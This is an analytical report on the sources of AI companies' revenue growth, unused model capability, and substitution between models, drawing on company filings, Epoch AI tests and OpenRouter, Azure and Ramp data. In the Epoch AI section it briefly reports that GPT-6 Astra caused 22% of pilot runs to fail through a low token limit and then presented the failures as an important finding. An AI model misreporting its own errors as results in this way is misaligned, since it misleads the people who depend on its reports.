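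Most of the growth over the full year seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. If that rate applied to all of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, those customers would account for $12.4 billion of the $17 billion in revenue a year later, or 73%. The true share may differ, because the measure covers only customers who meet certain conditions. The figure also doesn't distinguish new users from heavier use, because a company that extends Claude Code from 50 engineers to 5,000 counts as one existing customer.

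Anthropic writes that Claude Code "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do." An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has an incentive to credit a product that rivals cannot easily copy. Still, its usage-based revenue is so large that the growth is hard to explain without agents.

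### Price changes muddy the picture

Some of the revenue growth reflects higher charges for the same work. In August 2025, Anthropic's plan for large companies included enough usage for a typical working day. By April 2026, the plan charged $20 per seat each month plus the full developer price for every token, and OpenAI made a similar change that month. An Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic made its change in November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 was released, though existing customers were affected only when they renewed their contracts.

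The difference can be large for heavy users. Willison paid $100 a month for an individual Claude plan and used tokens that would have cost $1,200 at developer prices. A company that moved an employee with similar usage from a flat $100 fee to the new terms would pay about 12 times as much for the same work. Few companies can have faced an increase of that size, since most employees use far fewer tokens and companies would cut wasteful use. But even a doubling would account for part of the ninefold rise in spending by existing customers.

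Prices for individual models both rose and fell. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds when it released Opus 4.5, which made long agent runs much cheaper. Willison calculates that Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 because it split text into more tokens. That increase came in mid-April, after the period of fastest growth, so it can't have caused the peak.

Price changes don't explain why weekly Claude Code users doubled at the start of 2026 or why customers accepted the new terms. Willison sees the higher prices as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic had finally made something companies would pay for. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code, and went on to question the cost. It had set that budget in 2025, before coding agents became dependable.

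### The case for scale

Agents sold poorly until they had capable models. Cognition Labs presented Devin almost a year before Claude Code, but Devin failed most of the problems on SWE-bench. Liu and Han's tests showed that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of scaffold. If today's agents needed better base models, some credit for the agents' revenue belongs to the training runs that produced those models.

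The filing seems to support this, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models are key to growth. In *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许 summarises a SemiAnalysis discussion in which one participant said that about 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released since April.

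These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because when a company replaces a model with a better one at a similar price, most customers switch, and the new model soon accounts for most of the revenue even if total sales stay flat. The remaining 20%, which came from models already on sale before April, may be more informative. It comes to about $3.4 billion for the quarter, about two and a half times Anthropic's entire revenue a year earlier.

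A new model also isn't necessarily larger. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used far less training compute than Grok 4 did in 2025. Anthropic's revenue therefore grew twelvefold largely on models that did not set records for scale, though some may still have been larger than the Claude models they replaced.

### Did the largest models of 2026 raise revenue?

Fable 5 is the most likely example of a larger model bringing in new revenue. It is a version of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April but at first withheld from general sale because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Willison considers the arrival of these models in June and July a second turning point in ability, after November's coding agents.

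Fable 5 could not have added much to second-quarter revenue, because the US government placed it under export controls three days after its release in June, which took it off the market for a time. Revenue still grew by 144% that quarter. Growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, when the benefit of the larger models should have appeared.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period in which Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than its rivals'. Customers worried about how Anthropic retains data from Fable, many disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. A shortage of computing power may also have held back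 sales.

If Mowshowitz is right, the slowdown supports the view that model quality drives revenue, since customers bought less when Anthropic's models fell behind. But it doesn't show that customers wanted scale. GPT-6 Astra has the highest training compute estimate of any model, yet OpenAI's run rate rose by only about 25% between August and November, the same percentage as Anthropic's between the end of July and the end of October. The dates don't match exactly and the two companies may calculate run rates differently, but there is no sign of a large jump at OpenAI.

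Price may also matter. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. This premium is much smaller than GPT-4.5's, and Fable has the post-training that GPT-4.5 lacked. Larger models can evidently stay on the market under these conditions. Fable's share of Anthropic's revenue is not public.

### How much of the growth belongs to each cause

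Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $15.6 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. About $10.2 billion of that increase, or 65%, came by the second quarter of 2026, when Fable 5 was on general sale for only a few days. Fable could therefore have directly added at most $5.4 billion, about a third of the increase. The real figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic also sold more of its other models and products in the third quarter. Fable may also have raised revenue indirectly by keeping customers from switching to OpenAI.

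Software alone also explains only a small part of the growth. Claude Code accounted for at most about 14% of Anthropic's revenue run rate after ten months on the market, and its fastest known growth came after the models improved. Before that, it already had the coding scaffold and the price advantages of a flat subscription, but it made too many mistakes for many developers to rely on it.

Most of the $10.2 billion therefore came from better models in agents that already existed, along with price changes of unknown size. For OpenAI's agents, the improvement up to the end of 2025 was probably an elicitation gain, because the base model seems to have stayed the same. For Anthropic's, the split between post-training, more efficient training and a larger initial training run is unknown. Post-training is the most likely main cause, given how much reinforcement learning both companies did in 2025,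 but the accounts don't contain enough information to estimate its percentage share.

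## Why is much of what models can do left unused?

Programmers took up coding agents quickly once the agents became dependable, but most people use AI far less than its developers think they could. OpenAI calls this gap in use a "capability overhang", a term that can also mean ability nobody has yet drawn out of a model. The reason for the gap matters for demand, because use could grow for years without better models if people haven't yet learned to use abilities that already work. If the abilities aren't good enough for the work, growth has to wait until they are.

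### How OpenAI measured the gap

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026). OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT generated for each user and called the total "thinking capabilities". ChatGPT usually generates more of them for harder questions, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses AI. The analysis included only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

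| Comparison | Reasoning tokens per user | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Power user (95th percentile) and typical user (median) | 7 times as many | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical user | 15 times | More than 5 times |
| Leading and lagging countries | 3 times | Not given |

Power users got more reasoning per message and sent more messages. If the same people rank highest on both measures, they sent a little over twice as many messages as the typical user.

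The country comparison covers the roughly 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. Countries differed most in demanding uses. People in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages as people in a typical country, while the leading countries for information and creative media were only 46% ahead of a typical country. Companies that pay for ChatGPT also leave parts of it unused. Among active users of the Enterprise plan, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

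### Why more reasoning need not mean more value

Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model does, whether or not the user benefits. Someone who asks a vague question three times can use more tokens than someone who asks a clear question once. A new model that reaches the same answer with less reasoning would lower the count, though the user is no worse off.

The sevenfold gap also compares users with one another rather than with what the model could do for them. A statistician and a person who writes two letters a week could easily differ sevenfold even if both get everything they need from ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is a poor guide to the true ceiling, and thinks the real overhang is larger because the data leave out its most advanced customers.

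The country ranking is even weaker evidence. In a poor country, $20 a month is a large share of income, so the few people who pay it may be unusually keen users, as OpenAI acknowledges. Pakistan's high average covers only its Plus subscribers. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models, and that some of the 19% who never use data analysis may have no data to analyse.

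OpenAI links deeper use to productivity by citing a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would probably use more features and save more time, so the survey doesn't show that persuading everyone else to use those features would help. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, goes further in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), writing that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains". Heise objects that OpenAI's figures show no such causal link.

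OpenAI has a commercial interest in this reading because it earns more when people use more AI. Osborne's announcement also offers governments partnerships in education, health and other public services. The usage figures may well be accurate, but OpenAI presents low use as a problem for governments to solve by adopting its products.

A company can also use AI heavily and still be unsure what it gained. Uber, which spent its 2026 AI budget early, would presumably count as a power user by OpenAI's measure. Yet its president called the company's AI spending "harder to justify", according to TechRadar's *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*.

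### Do users lack skill, or have companies not adapted?

OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the way workers use AI. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he describes employees who give it tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or far too big, such as billion-dollar problems. OpenAI's example of better use is Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients. She set up versions of ChatGPT to draft replies to patients from national guidelines, and she checks and personalises each one. OpenAI reports that this saves her an estimated third of her time. Franke's case shows that a user can get much more from an existing model by setting it up well, but OpenAI chose the example, and one case doesn't show how many other doctors would save as much.

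Employees who are skilled with AI may still not improve their company's results. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter as saying that AI has made writing code faster but hasn't sped up deciding what to do with the code. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, and planning, review and approval take the rest. A coding agent that halves the writing time would shorten the whole process by only 15%. To gain more, the company has to change how it plans and approves work, which no individual user can do.

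Some companies also have good reasons to hold back. Peck reports that banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay when an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. In Estrada (2026), *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*, OpenAI's chief financial officer recalls that finance chiefs at the World Economic Forum in January wanted a clear return, clean data and simpler systems before they would use AI widely. Anthropic's filing for its share sale lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth.

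Surveys from 2026 show that far more companies use AI than profit from it, but their estimates of how many profit vary widely. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, reports that 37% of companies see the benefit in their profits. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI and just 6% see results. The gap between these figures suggests that the surveys define success very differently. The consultancy Bain found that 951 companies realised 38% of the value they expected from AI, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Business Value Capture Sits at 38%, Bain Finds*. Bain mostly attributes the shortfall to poor execution, a problem consultancies are paid to fix, but the companies may also have expected too much.

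None of these percentages measures how deeply companies use AI. A company where everyone occasionally asks a chatbot for help counts the same as one that has handed its invoicing over to AI. Company accounts are less prone to wishful thinking, and they show little effect from AI so far. Peck cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This could mean that companies are slow to reorganise around AI, just as factories took decades to benefit from electricity, or that AI is not yet much use to them.

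### Is the chatbot the wrong product?

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets a need many people have. In 2025, 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, or under three a day on average. Evans doubts that a better model would help people who can't think of anything to ask. A blank screen may leave them stuck, or a chatbot may be the wrong tool for their work.

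The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this complaint in 2024, before OpenAI's study. In a passage quoted by Willison, he criticised AI companies for acting as if prompting could replace carefully designed products. OpenAI took six months to release ChatGPT for the iPhone. Small obstacles remained in 2026, when Evans noticed that Claude Cowork asked office workers to install Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code.

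Evans is right that low use alone doesn't prove that valuable ability is going to waste. Some people have little need for what models can do, and others have needs that a cheaper model can meet. SemiAnalysis's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Ability that a task doesn't need will stay unused even if users are skilled and products are well designed.

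Past growth in use supports both views. ChatGPT's free chat window brought millions of people to an existing model, as Evans's emphasis on products would suggest, but Claude Code gained most of its users only after a better model came out.

### Can the models do the work?

OpenAI cites GDPval, its benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, as evidence that the unused ability exists. GPT-5.2 completed about 70% of the tasks to the level of industry experts. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI doubts that this result reveals much about actual jobs, because the economic effects of AI remained small even after models had matched the experts. Benchmark tasks can be easier or harder than everyday work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one benchmark whose reviewers ensured that instructions and materials were complete, and another whose makers used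 a language model to make the tasks harder.

Epoch AI has tried models on its own work. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI three tasks from his daily routine, each 30 to 60 minutes long, and it failed all three. By October, Epoch AI had expanded the test to 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

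The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because an editor would reject or revise the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager who didn't already understand the experiment could easily have believed this finding.

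Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, so they won't gain much from more time to revise if they can't tell which version is better.

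These results weaken the idea that models have a lot of unused ability that people only need to learn to use. If a model can't yet do a research assistant's job alone, training staff or reorganising won't let a company hand that job over to it. But work that meets 82% of the requirements can still save time for someone who knows how to correct it. The overhang is therefore more plausible where AI assists workers than where it replaces them, and OpenAI's measure doesn't separate the two.

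The result "none on any task" also sounds worse than it is. Before the October round, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always show failures on the rest. The test is also small and comes from a single organisation, and because it bans human help, users could not ask for changes as they ordinarily would. When Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graphic, for example, a user could have told it to simplify.

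Success rates are similarly low on freelance projects, which cover a broader range of work. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. In July 2026, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the increase is not due only to larger training runs.

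Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, sees the same unevenness within single tasks. He calls Fable 5.2 almost a general intelligence, but in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still finds parts of many tasks where it falls well behind people. One weak part can make the whole result unusable.

### How one missing function can block adoption

The sales-software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). A model can score well on average and still complete few tasks because small chances of failure add up over a task. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had an 89% chance of meeting each, it would complete 31% of such tasks. Raising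 that chance to 95% would nearly double the completion rate, to 60%.

The effect is even stronger when a model can't do one necessary step at all. Suppose an accounts department must find which of its 300 supplier contracts will renew automatically next month. An employee needs 5 minutes to read each contract, or 25 hours in total. A chatbot can find the renewal clause in seconds, but it can't access the company's files. For each contract, the employee spends 3 minutes finding and uploading the document and 1 minute checking the answer. The table shows how many hours the employee would spend in four situations.

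| | Chatbot can't open company files | Chatbot can open company files |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20 | 5 |
| Perfect model that needs no checking | 15 | Almost none |

The current model with file access saves 20 of the 25 hours, while even a perfect model without it saves only 10. If the department needs 8 hours to approve the software and learn to use it, the existing chatbot isn't worth adopting for this job, because it saves only 5. Once the chatbot can open the files, adopting it saves a net 12 hours. Use goes from zero to 300 contracts with no change to the model, so a modest elicitation gain can have a large effect on demand.

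A capability may go unused because a company doesn't permit it. ChatGPT's Apps feature, formerly called Connectors, can already link it to a company's internal sources, but a bank that fears leaks or rogue agents may keep such a feature switched off. Better security controls could increase adoption at that bank more than a better model would.

File access also helps little when a model lacks something else the task needs. Epoch AI gave its models a workspace, an account and the background a new employee would have, but they still fell short on tasks that needed judgement. Coding agents, by contrast, could already open files and run tests, so programmers could use better models immediately.

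## Do better models create new demand or take it from other models?

A new model can become popular without adding much to total AI use if most of its users switch from an older model. Its sales figures then greatly overstate the new demand, so economists try to estimate what those users would have bought if the new model had not existed.

### The diversion ratio

The *diversion ratio* is the share of a new product's sales that would otherwise have gone to a given rival:

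diversion ratio = (rival's sales without the new product − rival's sales with it) / new product's sales

Suppose a company releases a model that soon handles 100 units of use a day. Without the release, 60 of these would have gone to the company's older model, 10 to other companies' models, and 30 to no model. The diversion ratio is 0.6 for the older model and 0.1 for the other companies' models, and the remaining 0.3 is new demand, or market expansion.

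The company's total use rises by only 40 units, because 60 of the new model's 100 units come from the company's own older product. Of those 40 units, 30 are new demand and 10 come from competitors. Market expansion therefore accounts for most of the company's growth, even though most of the new model's use replaces use of existing models.

Nobody can observe what a rival would have sold without the new product, so researchers usually estimate it from the rival's sales just before the release.

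### Three releases in early 2025

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. Developers can easily switch models, so if they are replacing one model with another, the change should appear quickly in OpenRouter's data.

In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin used daily OpenRouter data from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to study three releases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without visibly reducing use of other models. Use of a new model generally rose fast and settled within weeks.

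These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't establish cause and effect. Fradkin has to assume that nothing else changed demand around the release date, and that the release did not automatically move users off a model being retired. OpenRouter's growth makes the first assumption doubtful, because a rival's use can stay level even as a new model takes some of it. In a New York University thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) reports that weekly traffic tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, or about 4% growth a week. At that rate, a rival with 100 units of use would have reached about 113 after 20 days. If it stays at 100 while a new model reaches 50, the diversion ratio could be as high as 13/50, or about 0.26.

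Users can also come from outside the marketplace. A developer who switches from buying directly from OpenAI to using Gemini through OpenRouter looks like new demand on OpenRouter, although total use has not changed. This could be common. Ramp issues corporate cards, so it can see which AI companies its business customers pay. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 86% of the businesses using platforms with many models also paid OpenAI in June 2026, and 93% paid Anthropic.

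The evidence from Gemini 2.5 Pro is also harder to interpret because Google first offered the model free, with a usage limit. Free access attracts experiments that nobody would have paid for, and the limit keeps developers from moving large amounts of work to the model. Both effects make market expansion look larger relative to substitution than it would be at the normal price.

### More releases and a second source of data

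Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the analysis to more releases and added data from Microsoft Azure. For each release on OpenRouter, they compared the new model with the five most popular existing models from 20 days before the release to 20 days after.

| New model | Price and access | Use of other leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fast and cheap | No visible loss |
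| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A leading model for coding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as the new model gained |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A free, limited version came about ten days earlier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fast and cheap | Little or no visible loss |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about as much as the new model gained |
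| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 | Free in some coding apps | No change in trend |

Grok Code Fast 1 is the strongest evidence that a new model can create demand. It took a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week of its launch in August 2025, and it is the only release that coincided with an unusual jump in the platform's total traffic. Usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the best coding model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. But xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, and users of the popular coding app Roo Code paid nothing for it, so developers may have used more AI because it was free rather than because it was better.

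Total traffic stayed close to its existing trend after the other releases. This weakens the claim that Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded the market, since a popular model that attracted mostly new use should have made total traffic grow faster. Demirer and colleagues suggest that any single model's effect was small compared with the platform's overall growth. If so, daily totals can't show whether the model expanded the market.

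MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the study, concludes that demand for new models rarely comes from other companies' models. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of six releases, all chosen because they were successful, and two of Google's rivals stopped growing after Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived. The narrower finding about Anthropic is more convincing, because both times the old Sonnet model's use fell immediately, by almost as much as the new model's use rose. But many developers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after its successor came out at the same price. The workshop summary suggests that testing a replacement may take more work than it seems, or that developers had built their applications around the older model.

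On Azure, the researchers could see which models each business used. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of businesses using each of the two most popular existing models fell steeply. Both shares had been fairly flat until then, so growth is less likely to have hidden or mimicked the effect of GPT-4o's release. But OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in those years, so the researchers could see customers moving between OpenAI's models but not whether Google or Anthropic lost any.

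Consumer apps seem to follow a similar pattern. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) describes research on worldwide app use from May 2023 to December 2025, in which every major launch coincided with growth across the market. But the market was growing nearly all the time, so a launch on any date would have coincided with growth. One of the researchers, Daniel McCarthy, also points to February 2026, when many people moved to Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Claude's active users rose sharply while OpenAI's stayed about the same. McCarthy reads this as market expansion, but if OpenAI would otherwise have kept growing, it ended up with fewer users than it would have had.

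### Why market shares mislead

Market shares on OpenRouter change so quickly that competition between companies looks stronger than the release studies suggest. In December 2025, the ten leading models handled about 60% of tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September and none in February, when they were not yet released. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI then gained a large share with Grok Code Fast 1.

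A company can lose market share without losing any use. If a model accounts for 40 of the 100 units of use on a platform, and a new model brings in another 60, the older model's share falls from 40% to 25% while its use stays the same. This is how xAI could take share from Anthropic and Google in August even though use of each of the other leading models stayed on trend.

Much of the turnover comes from companies replacing their own models. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time right after the new model's release. Developers working on trivia and marketing were slower to switch from older Gemini models. Different uses also require different levels of ability. On an index of benchmark results, the models used for programming averaged 0.51 in late 2025, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. A better coding model is of little use to a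 translation app, which partly explains why new models often don't reduce the use of competitors' models.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis revisited these patterns in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Using only OpenRouter data, they again found frequent turnover among the leading models, and no model led in every use.

### Businesses that use several models

A business that already uses several models can add a new one without dropping any. On Azure, the share of businesses using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. But most businesses that used at least two models in June 2025 sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most businesses were trying out models rather than relying on different ones for different tasks.

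These experiments can come before a sudden switch. Suppose a business uses 1,000 units a month, including 950 from its main model. It then tests a new model with an extra 50 units, which looks like market expansion. If the test goes well and the business moves its main work to the new model a few months later, the old supplier loses almost all of that customer's usage at once. A study of only the first 20 days would include the test but not the later switch.

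Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models, which appears to conflict with the Azure result. The results probably differ because the customers do. A coding app may offer thousands of programmers a choice of models, so it uses many models even if each programmer has a single favourite. The businesses on Azure also chose from a narrow range of models, and some may have used Claude or Gemini through other suppliers.

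### Open and proprietary models

Lisk used prices instead of releases to study substitution. Individual models rarely change price, so he combined them into 20 products, such as one company's most capable models or its cheapest ones. He then fitted a demand model in which users can switch more readily among open-weight models, or among proprietary models, than between the two groups.

The estimates show that when the price of a product rises by 10%, use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times as large as the second, with a 95% interval of 10 to 49. Differences in how people use the models may explain much of this gap. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that more than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling,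 while models from OpenAI and Anthropic led in many programming and knowledge tasks.

The thesis can't show how much a new model expands the market, because Lisk had to assume how much potential use lay outside the platform. Lisk set it equal to the use inside. When the assumed share outside was two-thirds, the demand model gave meaningless results. The thesis also mostly can't show one Sonnet model replacing another, because both would usually belong to the same combined product. The results do suggest that a new proprietary model would take more use from other proprietary models than from open ones, provided users respond to better models roughly as they do to lower prices.

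### What the releases can say about elicitation

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest of these releases to a pure elicitation gain, since it may just be Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. It mostly replaced its predecessor. The releases that appeared to expand the market were mainly models that were fast and cheap or available for free. This might mean that elicitation gains only move existing demand between models, while low prices create new demand.

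The evidence does not support that conclusion. OpenRouter's data did not include people who used Claude Code through an Anthropic account, so the study largely left out the product through which better models later brought Anthropic new users. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to write longer answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the same number of tokens could have meant fewer completed tasks.

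The window is also too short for new uses to appear. Existing customers can switch in a day when a better model costs about the same as the old one, but people who had no use for the old model may need months to find a use for the new one. For example, a 20-day window after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 would have ended on 14 December 2025, well before weekly Claude Code users doubled.

The releases also don't separate the effect of elicitation from that of other improvements, because the diversion ratio measures only where a new model's use came from. To isolate elicitation, a company would have to give some customers an improved version of the same base model, at the same price, and compare their total use of AI with that of other customers over several months. None of these studies included such an experiment.

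### Did Anthropic's growth reduce OpenAI's sales?

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do similar work, so the boom in coding agents in early 2026 is a good test of whether one company's products take demand from another's. The Ramp AI Index measures the share of American businesses on Ramp that pay each AI company. In January 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 16.7% to 19.5%, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.9%.

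Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* argues that Anthropic was not taking OpenAI's customers. About 4% of each company's business customers cancelled per month, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's new customers therefore seemed to be adding a second supplier.

OpenAI may still have lost sales to Anthropic, even though the two companies had similar cancellation rates. Cancellations of 4% a month lowered OpenAI's adoption by about 1.5 percentage points. Its adoption fell by only 0.9 points overall, so new customers must have added about 0.6 points. By the same calculation, new customers added about 3.5 points to Anthropic's adoption. OpenAI was losing sales mainly because it failed to win new customers, some of whom might have chosen it if Claude had been worse. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* supports this, reporting that in February Anthropic won about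 70% of the contests between the two companies for businesses buying AI for the first time, although OpenAI had been the fastest-growing supplier in 2025.

By April, Anthropic was ahead, with 34.4% of businesses using it and 32.3% using OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. If that figure also refers to April, we can work out how the shares of businesses using one company or both changed.

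| Share of businesses paying | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | about 20% | about 9% |
| Both | about 16% | about 23% |
| Anthropic only | about 4% | about 12% |
| At least one of them | about 40% | about 44% |

Anthropic's share rose by about 15 points over these three months, while OpenAI's fell by 3.6. The diversion ratio from OpenAI to Anthropic was about 0.24 if OpenAI's share would otherwise have stayed level, and higher if it would have grown. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by less than four points, from 46.8% to 50.6%, so most of Anthropic's gain came from businesses that already paid for AI. Many of them evidently kept paying OpenAI as well.

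Ramp's May newsletter also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, which seems to contradict Ramp's January conclusion. These customers can't all have left OpenAI, because they would be about 15% of all businesses, and only about 12% of businesses paid Anthropic without also paying OpenAI. Some must have switched from other suppliers, or kept paying OpenAI after moving some of their work to Anthropic.

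Counting customers can miss large shifts in use, because a business that moves nearly all of its programming from Codex to Claude Code still counts as an OpenAI customer if it keeps one ChatGPT subscription. The index also covers all of each company's products, so coding agents may not explain every gain. Politics may also have contributed, since the protest over OpenAI's Pentagon deal began in late February.

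OpenAI's share of customers later recovered. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced changes to the index's method in June, so later figures can't be compared with those from spring. Under the new method, OpenAI's share rose from 39.5% of businesses in June to 40.6% in September, and Anthropic's rose from 42.4% to 43.8%. Competition from Claude may have slowed the growth of OpenAI's total revenue but did not stop it.

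Spending data show faster shifts than customer counts. Ramp (2026) also tracks token purchases at a smaller, unrepresentative group of businesses. Between late September and late October, the group's total token spending rose by 8.9%, while OpenAI's share fell from 44.2% to 35.1% and Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. Spending on OpenAI therefore fell by about 14% and spending on Anthropic rose by about 28%, with OpenAI's loss in dollars equal to about 41% of Anthropic's gain.

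Yet the same businesses bought about 27% more tokens from OpenAI than a month earlier. OpenAI's revenue fell because its average price per token had dropped by 42%. The dollar figures suggest substantial substitution, but token use grew at both companies.

As both companies improve their cheaper models, those models can also take work from their larger, more expensive ones. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet drove the growth in tokens last summer. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all employees.

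## Does total spending grow when AI becomes more useful and cheaper?

When a business moves its work to a cheaper model, it spends less unless it also buys more. Total spending on AI therefore depends on how much more people buy when prices fall, and on whether better models give them new reasons to buy.

### Lower prices and stronger demand

A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price. A price cut moves buyers along the curve, so they buy more of the same product. A more useful product shifts the whole curve, so people want more of it at every price. A simple formula contains both effects:

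quantity = A · p^(−ε)

Here p is the price, A is the strength of demand, and ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by one percent. Multiplying by the price gives total spending:

spending = A · p^(1 − ε)

When A doubles, spending doubles. A lower price raises spending only if ε is greater than 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves that this threshold also holds for other demand curves. The table shows how a tenfold price fall changes spending when A stays the same.

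| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | 0.63 times as much |
| 1.0 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |

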